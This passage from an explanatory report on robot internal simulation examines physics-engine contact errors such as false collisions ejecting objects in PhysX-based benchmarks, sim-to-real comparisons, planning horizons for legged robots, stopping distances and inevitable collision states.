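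The researchers measured the real friction coefficient by tilting the surface until the cube slid, and got 0.18. None of the engines performed best at that value, and Bullet's best value was twice as high. The fitted value partly makes up for other faults in each contact model. Since the errors depended strongly on friction, a robot that used the correctly measured coefficient in its simulator would get worse predictions than those in the table.

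Fitting doesn't remove the error in other experiments either. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) fitted MuJoCo's contact settings to recorded real motion. The simulation then matched the real motion much better, but a gap remained.

### A robot landing from a jump

Acosta and colleagues' second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They started each simulation just before landing, applied the motor forces recorded on the real robot, and compared the simulated and real motion over the next 50 ms. They left out Bullet because it couldn't represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes.

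Drake and MuJoCo both predicted the robot's vertical speed closely throughout the impact. MuJoCo had the smaller error this time, but its model of Cassie's legs was also more complete. Both engines did poorly when the robot landed on the backs of its feet. The simulated robot twisted too far because its feet touched the ground only at points, which don't resist twisting the way the real feet's area of contact did.

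These results cover a twentieth of a second. The researchers chose such a short window to keep errors in the rest of the robot's model from building up. They also shifted the robot's recorded height by up to 2 cm so that the simulated feet would touch the ground at the right moment. A robot deciding whether a jump is safe would have to predict for itself when it will land, and then simulate long enough to find out whether it falls.

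### A can that leaves its basket at 22 m/s

The cube and Cassie tests measured errors of a few centimetres or degrees. In October 2026, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger error in RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks that runs on PhysX and that researchers use to compare robot controllers. In one task, a robot controlled by a neural network called LingBot-VA had to put a drinks can into a basket. The robot put the can in and let go. In the next 4 ms step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

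The researchers traced the cause to a single number. PhysX represented the can as 22 convex pieces and the basket as 54. To find the distance between two pieces, it uses a standard method called GJK, which narrows down the closest points by testing small sets of points, such as the corners of a triangle. The method breaks down if the three corners lie almost on a line, so the engine discards such triangles. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle when

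|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two of its sides in metres, and |ab × ac| is twice its area. The limit works out at an area of about 1.7 cm². It is meant to catch triangles that are too thin, but because it is a fixed number, it also catches well-shaped triangles that are merely small. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm falls below it. The thin wall of a basket consists of pieces about that size.

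When PhysX discards a good triangle, the search stops early and returns the wrong points. The engine may then measure from the far side of the wall and count the gap between the can and the wall, plus the wall's thickness, as an overlap. In the first example, the two pieces were 21 mm apart, far enough that the engine should have recorded no contact, but it reported an overlap of 27.5 mm. Over 99 such events in the can task, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. The can had moved less than 1 mm in the step.

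The solver then removed the overlap within one step, as it would a real one. Moving 21.5 mm in 4 ms takes a speed of 5.4 m/s, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.4 m/s. The can that reached 22 m/s was an extreme case.

### How often the can decided the score

On the five RoboTwin tasks that involve thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA failed 44 times in 260 attempts, and 40 of those failures contained an ejection or a similar event. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of the 146 failures contained such an event. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way.

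To test whether ejections had caused the failures, Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failed attempts in which an object was ejected. They kept the robot commands the same but, for a fraction of a second, limited the speed at which PhysX could push the ejected object out of an overlap to 1 m/s. With this limit, 21 of the 40 attempts succeeded. As a check, they applied the same limit to 133 attempts without an ejection, and no outcome changed.

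The replays also showed the opposite error. LingBot-VA had succeeded in 19 attempts that contained an ejection, sometimes because the can flew up and landed back in the basket. When the researchers replayed these with the limit, 10 failed. The counts are approximate because LingBot-VA might have issued different commands if the object had stayed put. Still, they suggest an ejection is about twice as likely to make a good action look bad as to make a bad one look good.

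### Three engines, one overlap

Zhou and colleagues then removed the robot and placed the can in its basket at 300 positions, nearly all of which overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. This tested how engines deal with an overlap that is really there:

| Engine and settings | Can thrown out of place | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s | 2.6 ms |
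| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.9 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver rounds | 90% | 16.8 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.1 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.6 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 2.0 m/s | 10.6 ms |

Increasing the number of solver rounds, which an engineer might try first to improve accuracy, nearly doubled the exit speed. MuJoCo did much better by default because it spreads the correction over about ten steps, but it threw the can far more often once the researchers made its contacts stiffer. Bullet likewise pushed a can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s with its default settings, but at over 10 m/s with a stronger correction. How violently an engine separates two bodies depends at least as much on its settings as on its type.

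Limiting the separation speed can also cause failures. When Zhou and colleagues left the 1 m/s limit on for whole attempts at a similar basket task, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent, because the limit also changed contacts that the task depended on.

The proper fix was to lower the threshold. NVIDIA had already reduced it to 2⁻⁴⁶ in PhysX 5.4.0, but the simulator that RoboTwin uses still contained the older version. With the smaller threshold, all 20 false contacts that the researchers had traced disappeared, and four real ones were unchanged. In new attempts at the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, compared with 89 before, and no objects were ejected. Its results on 39 other tasks barely changed.

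The repaired engine still mishandles real overlaps. In a standard test scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one and sinks 32 mm into it. With either threshold, PhysX shot the light cube away at 63 m/s, nearly five times the speed it could have reached by falling. MuJoCo handled the scene correctly. Zhou and colleagues also found false contacts in the version of PhysX that runs on graphics processors, where this threshold has no effect, and they have not found the cause of all of them.

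### Overlaps at the start of a rollout

Objects can also overlap before a simulation begins. LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs on MuJoCo, includes 2,000 stored starting arrangements. Zhou and colleagues found that in 650 of them, objects extended into the floor or table by up to 38 mm. MuJoCo pushed these objects out at up to 1.8 m/s. They came to rest before the robot acted, so the overlaps hardly affected the scores.

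A robot with an internal simulation has no such settling time. It builds a new world model at every decision, from sensor readings that may be off by a centimetre or two. If a can is standing against a wall, an error of that size can place it inside the wall at the start of every rollout. The result depends on the engine. With RoboTwin's settings, PhysX pushed the can out of a 10 mm overlap at only 0.04 m/s but out of a 20 mm overlap at 4.2 m/s, so doubling a modest sensing error would make the simulated can shoot away from the wall instead of barely moving.

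This also means the causes on Winfield's list can combine. The sensing error alone would have put the can 2 cm out of place, and the contact model would have left a correctly placed can at rest.

### Objects that slip from a gripper, or stick to it

Engines also produce different results when a robot has to hold on to an object. *GS-Playground* (2026) had a simulated arm grip a cube, a ball and a bottle and shake them hard, with 30 trials per object. Two versions of MuJoCo dropped the object in all 90 trials, and a third kept hold in at most four. Isaac Sim, which runs on PhysX, and Genesis each kept hold in 60. The standard version of the paper's own engine never dropped an object.

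The test compared the engines only with each other, not with a real arm, so the perfect score may mean that the new engine simulates too firm a grip. Still, the choice of engine could reverse a robot's decision about whether it can swing a bottle over someone's head.

The opposite fault occurred in RoboLab, another set of simulated tasks that runs on PhysX. Zhou and colleagues searched 4,800 attempts for objects that kept moving with the gripper after it had opened, and found 179 cases. They examined 20 of these, and in 10 the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it. In one, a drill hung from a single finger of the open gripper, beyond the edge of the table. A robot relying on that rollout would open its gripper and drop the drill on the floor.

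### Matched tests on real and simulated robots

Despite these faults, several groups published comparisons in late 2026 that show close agreement between the performance of simulated and real robots. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, ran the same neural networks on real robots and in matched simulations, for 22 combinations of robot and task. They scored performance from 0 to 1 based on the stages completed. The real and simulated scores differed by 0.04 on average and by 0.11 at most, with a correlation of 0.97.

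*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated trials of 16 household tasks that depend heavily on contact, such as pulling out a drawer or pouring marbles. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a pair of arms and attempted each task three times in reality and three times in simulation. It succeeded in 45.8 per cent of the real trials and 41.7 per cent of the simulated ones. The number of successes was the same for ten tasks and differed by one for the other six.

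That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten matching tasks were either too hard or too easy to expose small errors in the physics. The model failed every time in both settings on seven of them and always succeeded on the other three. On the remaining six tasks, the model did worse in simulation than in reality on four and better on two. One difference clearly came from the physics. After the robot had stacked one cup inside another and let go, the cups toppled in one simulated trial and in none of the real ones. Another came from the scoring, because people judged by eye whether a real charger lined up with its socket, while the simulation applied a fixed tolerance.

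More basically, matching success rates don't show that an internal simulation can predict which actions will fail. Suppose 20 of 100 actions end badly in reality, and 20 end badly in simulation. Both success rates are 80 per cent, even if the two groups of 20 have no action in common. The simulation would then show all 20 dangerous actions ending well. In the benchmarks, the model also observed the scene and corrected its actions as it went along, so it could recover from a contact that went slightly wrong. It could therefore reach the same score in simulation and in reality even if its movements differed.

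Replaying recorded commands comes closer to testing a single rollout. Yang and colleagues recorded a real robot handling five objects, one recording each, and sent the same commands to simulated robots. They fitted the contact settings in MuJoCo and copied them to PhysX. In PhysX, the copied settings reduced the position error for a kettle from about 39 to 26 mm, but increased it for a sponge from 25.5 to 524.6 mm because the simulated gripper failed to lift the sponge. A shuttlecock and a pen rolled away before the gripper closed.

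The researchers later got all three tasks to work in PhysX by adjusting the stiffness and damping for that engine. As with the cube's friction, the settings that worked depended on both the object and the engine, so a robot can't rely on material properties fitted in a different simulator.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their repair made simulated scores better predictors of real ones. They ranked five neural networks in the original engine, in the repaired one and on a real two-armed robot. A network called HyVLA came first in the original engine but fourth on the real robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the real one. This result is encouraging but fragile, because each network had only 30 real trials and HyVLA's score in the repaired engine varied. Its success rate was 94 per cent over the 100 attempts used for the ranking but 98 per cent over 200 further attempts, which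 would have put it level with the leaders.

### Which way the verdict goes wrong

It's tempting to sort the faults into those that hide danger and those that invent it. A missed collision usually hides danger and a false one usually invents it, but most faults can do either, depending on what the robot is trying to do:

| Fault | How it can produce a false-safe verdict | How it can produce a false-unsafe verdict |
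|---|---|---|
| Missed collision | An arm swings through a shelf | A cup falls through the table the robot puts it on |
| False collision | An obstacle flies out of the robot's path | A correctly placed can flies out of its basket |
| Too little bounce | A dropped ball stays on the table instead of bouncing off | A ball stays in the robot's path instead of bouncing clear |
| Grip too strong | The robot shakes a bottle without dropping it | An object won't come off the open gripper |
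| Grip too weak | An object the robot should release slips free when the real one would jam | The robot drops a bottle it could have carried |

An engineer therefore can't make an internal simulation cautious simply by choosing the contact model that registers more collisions or weaker grips.

### The same engines inside a robot

All these experiments ran offline, on computers with plenty of time. Part of the evidence applies directly to a robot's internal simulation, because a robot that runs the same engine runs the same code. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact routine outside the simulator on the recorded positions and got the same false contacts. A robot that used this version of PhysX to test where to put a can could get them too.

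The accuracy figures carry over less well, and they probably overstate how accurate the engines would be elsewhere. Acosta and colleagues fitted the engines' settings to hundreds of tosses of one cube on one table. A robot that meets an unfamiliar object has to guess its friction and stiffness, and may also have to use longer steps or fewer solver rounds to finish the simulation in time. Some legged robots run MuJoCo while they move, but they mostly need to predict the contact between their own feet and the ground, which engineers can calibrate in advance.

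None of these studies compared an internal simulation's predictions with the outcomes of the same actions, so it is unknown how often contact errors would change a robot's decisions. The proportion of failed benchmark attempts that contained an ejection can't serve as an estimate, because those attempts were long and came from tasks in which objects rest against thin walls.

Repeating the test may help more with false collisions than with a missing rule. Zhou and colleagues returned to 21 failed attempts at the can task and had LingBot-VA take over one second before the ejection, with the faulty engine unchanged. LingBot-VA moved slightly differently and succeeded in 10 of them. The false contact depended on the exact positions of the can and the basket, so a robot that starts a new rollout from fresh sensor readings half a second later might well get a different result. A simulator that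 lets a fast arm pass through a shelf may also give different results from one test to the next, but a single false "safe" result can be enough for the robot to start the swing.

A robot could also check its rollouts for impossible motion. Zhou and colleagues' program flags an object if a contact sets it moving at more than 1.5 times the speed that a fall or a push from the robot could explain. In the can task, five engineers agreed that 37 of 40 flagged events were physically implausible, but in two other sets of tasks, fewer than a third of the flags were real errors. The program also took 7.5 to 11.6 ms to record each 4 ms step in RoboTwin's simulator, so the simulation ran slower than real time. A robot that has to simulate dozens of actions between two decisions would need a much faster version, perhaps one that checks only the speeds of nearby objects.

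## How far ahead a robot must simulate: legged robots with horizons under a second

Even with accurate sensing and realistic collisions, a robot can approve a dangerous action because its simulation ends before the hazard would occur. The e-pucks typically simulated 10 seconds ahead. Several recent walking robots can walk, climb and keep their balance while simulating less than half a second ahead. They mainly use their simulations to control their own bodies. Half a second would be far too short for a robot that relied on simulation alone to avoid walls and stairwells.

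### Thirty rollouts, a hundred times a second

The walking robots use model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short stretch of movement with a model of itself, carries out only the beginning, and then plans again from new measurements. Winfield's loop restarts in the same way, but it sorts actions into safe and unsafe, while model predictive control gives each simulated movement a cost, a number that rises with anything undesirable, such as distance from the target, a tilted body or wasted effort.

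*Real-Time Whole-Body Control of Legged Robots with Model-Predictive Path Integral Control* (Alvarez-Padilla, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a Go1, a four-legged robot about 24 cm tall. A hundred times a second, a workstation cabled to the robot ran 30 rollouts in the MuJoCo simulator, each covering 0.4 seconds in 10 ms steps. Every rollout tried a random variation of the current plan. To limit the number of possible variations, the program chose only four target positions per joint and joined them with a smooth curve.

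The program then averaged the 30 movements, giving each the weight

w_n = exp(−(C_n − C_min)/λ) / Σ exp(−(C_m − C_min)/λ), summed over all rollouts m

where

- w_n is the weight of rollout n;
- C_n is its cost, and C_min is the lowest cost of any rollout;
- λ sets how strongly the average favours the best rollouts.

The researchers used λ = 0.1. A rollout that scores 0.1 worse than the best one counts 37 per cent as much, and one that scores 0.5 worse counts less than 1 per cent as much. The weighted average stays close to the best rollouts, but the program has not simulated it. If one rollout passes a post on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right, their average can run into the post. Winfield's evaluator avoids this problem because it accepts or rejects whole actions.

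Each of the Go1's decisions used 12 seconds of simulated time, compared with a budget of 300 seconds for the e-puck. But the Go1's program made 100 decisions a second and the e-puck's made two, so the Go1's workstation had to simulate 1,200 times faster than real time, twice the e-puck's rate, with much more detailed physics. A 10-second horizon would have required simulating 30,000 times faster than real time.

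Using the method, the real Go1 walked and climbed a box about as tall as itself. It also pushed a 3.5 kg box to a target a metre ahead in 9 of 10 trials. When the target was also 75 cm to the right, it succeeded in 6 of 10. Alvarez-Padilla and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger reality gap, because pushing sideways involves more complicated contact between robot and box. With so few trials, though, the difference could be chance.

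Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, also ran MuJoCo while the robot was operating, but their program searched for movements by repeatedly adjusting one plan. It simulated the current plan, calculated how small changes to the joint commands would affect the plan's score, and used the results to improve it. Between plan updates, a simpler rule corrected the robot's movement about 300 times a second.

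| | Go1, random variations | Go1 and Go2, adjusted plan | H1 humanoid, adjusted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 0.4 s | 0.35 s | 0.5 s |
| Simulated time step | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| New plans per second | 100 | about 50 | about 50 |

With the adjusted plan, the four-legged robots walked to targets that a user moved on a screen, and the Go1 also walked on its hind legs and did a handstand. The full-sized H1 trotted in place. Zhang and colleagues report no success rates for these demonstrations, but they compared the H1 with and without the correction rule over 8 seconds. The rule improved tracking by about 30 per cent. Without it, the robot briefly lost control and needed its overhead frame for support.

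Both groups used motion capture to measure the robot's position, as Blum and colleagues had done with the e-pucks. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well the method works with a robot's own sensors. Zhang and colleagues name the reliance on motion capture as a main obstacle to using the method outside the laboratory.

With MuJoCo's default contact settings, the simulated feet slipped, and the program responded with jerky commands that could have been dangerous on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the simulated contacts resist sliding more strongly, which doubled the time for one round of planning from about 10 to 20 ms. Doubling the horizon instead would have added roughly the same computing time.

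### What happens when the horizon changes

Alvarez-Padilla and colleagues compared different horizons, but only on a simulated robot. It walked best with a horizon of 40 to 50 time steps, or 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, and worse with a longer one. Zhang and colleagues did not compare different horizons.

The researchers suspect that 30 rollouts were too few to explore the many possible movements in a longer run. The four target positions per joint may also have been a limit, because spreading them over a longer run makes the planned movement coarser. The researchers slowed the simulated world down so that planning always finished in time, which rules out a shortage of computing time. They also ran the test in two simulators. In one of them, MuJoCo, the planner and the test world used the same physics, so the reality gap can't have been the cause.

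Other robots have done better with longer horizons. In *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid lost its balance with a horizon of 0.6 seconds but completed the same movement with 1.2 seconds, because it adjusted its foot placement earlier. *BiConMP* (2022) found that a longer horizon made walking steadier when the robot replanned slowly, but with no visible benefit beyond a threshold. The researchers had no good numerical measure of steadiness, so this finding rests on observation.

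A much shorter horizon can also work if another part of the software does the long-range planning. In *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated G1 humanoid a horizon of 50 ms. The robot walked at 0.1 m/s and recovered from a 245-newton forward push lasting 0.12 seconds. A separate planner set the timing of the steps and the usual position for each foot. The controller also received the exact force of the push, which a real robot would have to estimate. The researchers attribute falls under harder forward pushes to the controller's limited ability to slow the body within the available stepping horizon.

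These results don't give a single best horizon for legged robots. *A Model Predictive Capture Point Control Framework for Robust Humanoid Balancing* (2023) uses a horizon of one to two walking steps, a more natural unit than seconds. A robot that is about to fall can usually recover only by putting a foot in the right place, so its simulation has to include at least the next step.

### How far ahead a robot must look to stop

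The minimum look-ahead for a robot that has to stop before a hazard depends on its speed and brakes. Suppose it travels at speed v, takes a time τ to detect the hazard, compute a response and begin braking, and then slows down at a constant rate a.

During the reaction time, the robot covers a distance of v × τ. Braking takes v/a seconds, and because the speed falls steadily from v to zero, the average speed while braking is v/2. The braking distance is therefore v/2 × v/a, or v²/(2a). Altogether the robot needs

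time to stop = τ + v/a

distance to stop = vτ + v²/(2a)

Suppose a robot is moving at v = 2 m/s, brakes at a = 2 m/s² and has a delay of τ = 0.5 s before braking starts. It takes 1.5 seconds and 2 m to stop. A rollout of 0.35 seconds covers 0.7 m. A wall would first appear in the simulation when it was 0.7 m away, and the robot would hit it at full speed, because it travels 1 m before it starts to slow down.

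With the same brakes and reaction time, the shortfall grows with speed:

| Speed | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Distance covered in 0.35 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.75 s | 0.31 m | 0.18 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 0.75 m | 0.35 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 2 m | 0.7 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.5 s | 6 m | 1.4 m |

A robot can detect a fixed wall in time with a horizon somewhat shorter than its stopping time. At a constant 2 m/s, the simulated robot covers the 2 m stopping distance in one second. But to confirm that braking will work, the rollout has to include the braking and run for the full 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop. Otherwise the simulation would miss a collision with a person who stepped into the robot's path during the last half second, while it was still moving.

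Half a second is also a slow reaction time for robots that replan every 10 or 20 ms. With τ = 0.05 s, the robot in the example would need only 1.1 m to stop. With a horizon of 0.35 s, it would still hit the wall, at about 1.3 m/s. It could avoid fixed obstacles only at speeds up to 1.2 m/s.

### Why a short horizon is enough for balance

A walking robot can fall over in less time than a driving robot takes to hit a distant wall, so the stopping calculation doesn't show that the walking robots' horizons are too short. A robot balancing on its feet behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If nothing corrects it, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s².

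For a centre of mass 25 cm above the ground, roughly right for a Go1, this time is 0.16 seconds. In a 0.35-second run, an uncorrected lean grows about ninefold. For a humanoid with its centre of mass at 90 cm, the time is 0.3 seconds, and a lean grows about fivefold in half a second. A bad choice of movement therefore clearly affects the cost before the simulation ends.

Small errors in the measured lean grow just as fast. In the general error bound, L is about 1.065 per 10 ms step for the smaller robot. Over one second, an uncorrected error would grow more than 500-fold, so a much longer prediction is reliable only if the simulated robot also corrects its balance as it goes.

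In these experiments, people or other software handled anything beyond the simulation's horizon. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the user chose where the robot should walk. Alvarez-Padilla and colleagues entered the shape of difficult terrain into MuJoCo and set waypoints for the robot to follow. They call model predictive control "fundamentally myopic" and suggest combining it with a planner that covers the whole route.

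Other legged robots already divide the work. *Locomotion on Constrained Footholds via Layered Architectures and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a Go2 crossing a row of small blocks. It compared four options for where to step, while a lower layer of software controlled its legs. Le Cleac'h, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control*, had a Go1 follow movements computed in advance, such as standing up against a wall. The robot's horizon was typically shorter than the movement, but the advance plan covered the rest.

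A program can also account for the future without simulating it by adding a terminal cost, which uses the state at the end of the run to estimate the cost of everything that happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' cost function has a similar term for balance, which penalises movements that take the capture point, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest, outside the area between the feet. In the pendulum model, the capture point lies v × √(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, or 15 cm for a humanoid moving forward at 0.5 m/s. The program can therefore detect a coming fall without simulating the robot until it hits the floor.

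The same idea works for walls. At the end of each run, the program compares the robot's braking distance, v²/(2a), with the distance left to the nearest obstacle. If a robot moving at 2 m/s starts a 0.35-second run 1.5 m from a wall, it ends the run with 0.8 m left but needs 1 m to stop. The program therefore rejects the action, even though the simulated robot never touched the wall. This check needs almost no extra computing time, but the wall has to be in the world model, so the robot's sensors must cover the full stopping distance even if the simulated run is shorter.

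### Collisions that no action can avoid

A robot moving at 2 m/s with a wall 0.8 m ahead has not yet collided with anything. But if it has no room to turn, it can't avoid the wall, because braking alone takes 1 m. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama named this kind of situation in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A state is an inevitable collision state if every movement the robot could make from it leads to a collision at some point. In symbols,

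s is an inevitable collision state if, for every φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision

where

- s is the state of the robot, including its position and speed;
- φ is one possible sequence of commands, continuing without end;
- φ(s, t) is the state that the robot reaches after t seconds if it starts in s and follows φ.

A textbook page, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a large wall. At low speed, few states other than the collisions themselves make a collision inevitable, but the number of such states grows dramatically with speed.

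An internal simulation with a short horizon can fail badly in such a state. If the wall is 0.8 m away and the horizon is 0.35 seconds, every action at 2 m/s or less ends the simulation without a collision, so the evaluator wrongly classifies them all as safe. A fraction of a second later, it will classify them all as unsafe, but by then the robot has no safe action left.

In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) derived three conditions for avoiding collisions. A robot deciding how to move should account for its own dynamics, such as its braking distance, and for how the objects around it will move. It should also look ahead without a time limit, or at least until it reaches its goal, if the goal is a safe place.

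The second condition can change the result a great deal. If an object is coming towards the robot at speed v_b, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is retreating at the same speed. If it reacts at once, it needs a distance of (v + v_b)²/(2a). For a robot moving at 2 m/s and an object approaching at 1.5 m/s, this is about 3.1 m, three times the distance for a fixed wall.

The third condition is needed because no fixed horizon is long enough for every case. For example, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s might enter a long corridor with no side exits, while a cart that won't stop follows 10 m behind at 1.5 m/s. The cart will catch the robot after 20 seconds. A 10-second simulation shows no collision, although the robot is already trapped unless the corridor ends within 20 m. If the cart starts 100 m behind, the collision comes after 200 seconds.

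The condition is much weaker when nothing else moves. Fraichard notes that a horizon equal to the robot's stopping time is then enough. A robot that has stopped in an empty spot can stay there, so it doesn't need to simulate any further ahead.

Fraichard then checked the methods used by several robots that had already operated among the public. The tour guide Rackham treated moving people as stationary. The tour guides Rhino, Minerva and Robox did too, although their method considered whether they could stop in time. An automated wheelchair called MAid predicted people's movements but ignored collisions beyond a certain time ahead. Each robot violated at least one condition, yet all had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard suggested that this was only because people got out of the way, and that the robots could have collided with blind people. He offered this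 as a provocative conjecture, without measurements to support it.

### Plans that end in a safe state

A robot that tested directly for an inevitable collision state would have to check every possible movement over an unlimited time. Fraichard admits that an earlier application of the idea to a car-like vehicle used a time limit for efficiency, which violated his own third condition.

A robot can get the same protection from a single plan, as long as that plan ends in a state the robot can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still where nothing will hit it. At each later decision, the robot looks for a new plan that also ends safely, and continues with the old one if it can't find any. A robot that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one, even though each plan lasts only a few seconds.

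For the robot moving at 2 m/s, a plan might be 0.35 seconds of walking followed by one second of braking. The software could simulate the walking in detail and calculate the braking with a formula, and it would not have to simulate the rest of the journey.

The protection depends on the world model containing everything in the robot's path, and on the robot treating space that its sensors can't reach as possibly occupied. If its view ends at a corner 1 m away, it must be able to stop within that metre. The brakes also have to work as expected. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate from 2 to 1 m/s², the robot needs 3 m to stop instead of 2, so it might hit a wall even though its plan seemed to end safely.

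The final state must also be as safe as the software assumes. The Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over because its software treated the edge of the road as a safer place to stop, but a woman was under the car. A vehicle that stops on a railway crossing isn't safe either. A walking robot can't freeze mid-step, so its plan has to end in a stable stance or a state from which it can reach one.

Even standing still doesn't guarantee safety among people, because someone can walk into a stationary robot. *Motion Safety with People* argues that no robot sharing space with people can guarantee that collisions will never happen, and considers weaker guarantees, such as that the robot will already be at rest if a collision occurs. Fraichard points out in a later article that if every moving object followed such a rule, there would be no collisions.

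Even this weaker guarantee is hard to meet. Suppose a person can walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s, and the robot has the same brakes and half-second reaction time as before. At 2 m/s, it needs 2 m and 1.5 seconds to stop. In that time the person can walk 2.25 m towards it, so the robot has to keep 4.25 m clear. If someone is 2 m away, it can drive at no more than about 0.85 m/s, and if someone is within 75 cm, it can't move at all.

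In a crowd, a robot with such a rule would spend much of its time waiting. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found the same problem with avoiding every possible inevitable collision state in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*. They proposed estimating the probability of a collision from each state and accepting a small risk. The robot can then keep moving, but its safety is no longer guaranteed, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the software predicts people's movements. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports achieving safety for unlimited time in two special cases, but notes that this isn't possible in general.

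### Why a shorter horizon can lead to better decisions

Prediction errors usually grow with the horizon, so looking further ahead can make a robot's decisions worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner with a poor model can make better decisions with a shorter horizon, even with unlimited computing time.

They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a fixed number of states. In each state, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with a certain probability. The agent values later rewards less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. This gives it a soft horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2 steps for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

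Their explanation is overfitting, in which a method with too many options picks one that fits the errors in its data. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. If the agent considers only the immediate reward, normally just one policy can be the best, whatever the model predicts about later states. With a longer horizon, the model's predictions matter more, and many more policies could be the best. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could be the best under some model when γ is close enough to 1. The more policies the agent can choose from, the more likely it is that one will look good only because the model is wrong. Artificial evolution exploited faults in the Khepera simulator in a similar way.

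Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent knows the rewards and estimates only the probabilities of moving between states, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_e − γ)/((1 − γ_e)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

where

- R is the largest possible reward in one step;
- γ_e is the discount factor that defines the agent's real objective;
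- γ is the discount factor it uses for planning, no larger than γ_e;
- S and A are the numbers of states and actions;
- N is the number of policies that could be the best at this γ;
- n is the number of observations of each action in each state.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as γ rises and disappears when γ equals γ_e. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best horizon therefore tends to be intermediate, and it gets longer as the model improves.

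The formula is too loose to set a horizon in practice. With γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, its first term alone is 98R, while the agent's total reward can never exceed 100R. The experiments provide the evidence that the effect is large.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions. For each world, they collected data from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of 10 steps and repeated this 1,000 times for each amount of data. They built a model from each data set, found the best policy in that model for each of eleven values of γ, and tested each policy in the true world with γ_e = 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. The agents did best with a horizon of two or three steps, although they were tested on rewards over about 100 steps.

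A second experiment used an accurate model of a much larger world, but the planner could sample only some of the possible futures. A medium planning depth again worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000, then 100,000. This resembles the result for the simulated Go1, where the physics was exact but 30 rollouts were apparently too few to benefit from a longer horizon.

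Jiang and colleagues' result applies only partly to a robot's safety. Their models were wrong because they had too little data, so more observations would shrink the errors, but a simulator with no rule for missing floor stays wrong however much the robot drives. The experiments also measured average reward in worlds without rare disasters. If a stairwell is ten steps away, an agent that plans two steps ahead won't take it into account, even if a longer prediction would be unreliable. The result is a reason not to rely on detailed predictions beyond the point where the model is accurate, but a robot still has to look ahead at least as far as its stopping distance.

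A robot can look further ahead without simulating everything in detail by using a cruder model for the later part of the simulation. *Model Hierarchy Predictive Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) proposed this for legged robots, with a model of the whole body for the near future and a simpler one after that. *Right Model, Right Time* (2026) applied a similar method to a simulated two-legged robot and reduced the planning time. Some settings made the robot unstable, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the mix of models or the horizon was the cause, because changing one also changed the other.

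A robot can also slow down until its stopping time fits within the period that its simulator predicts well. To stop within a horizon of T seconds, it can travel no faster than a × (T − τ), where a is its braking rate and τ is its reaction time. A robot with a half-second reaction time and a braking rate of 2 m/s² can travel at 2 m/s if its simulator is accurate enough for 1.5 seconds, but must slow to 1 m/s if the simulator is accurate enough for only one second.

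## Robots that plan with learned world models

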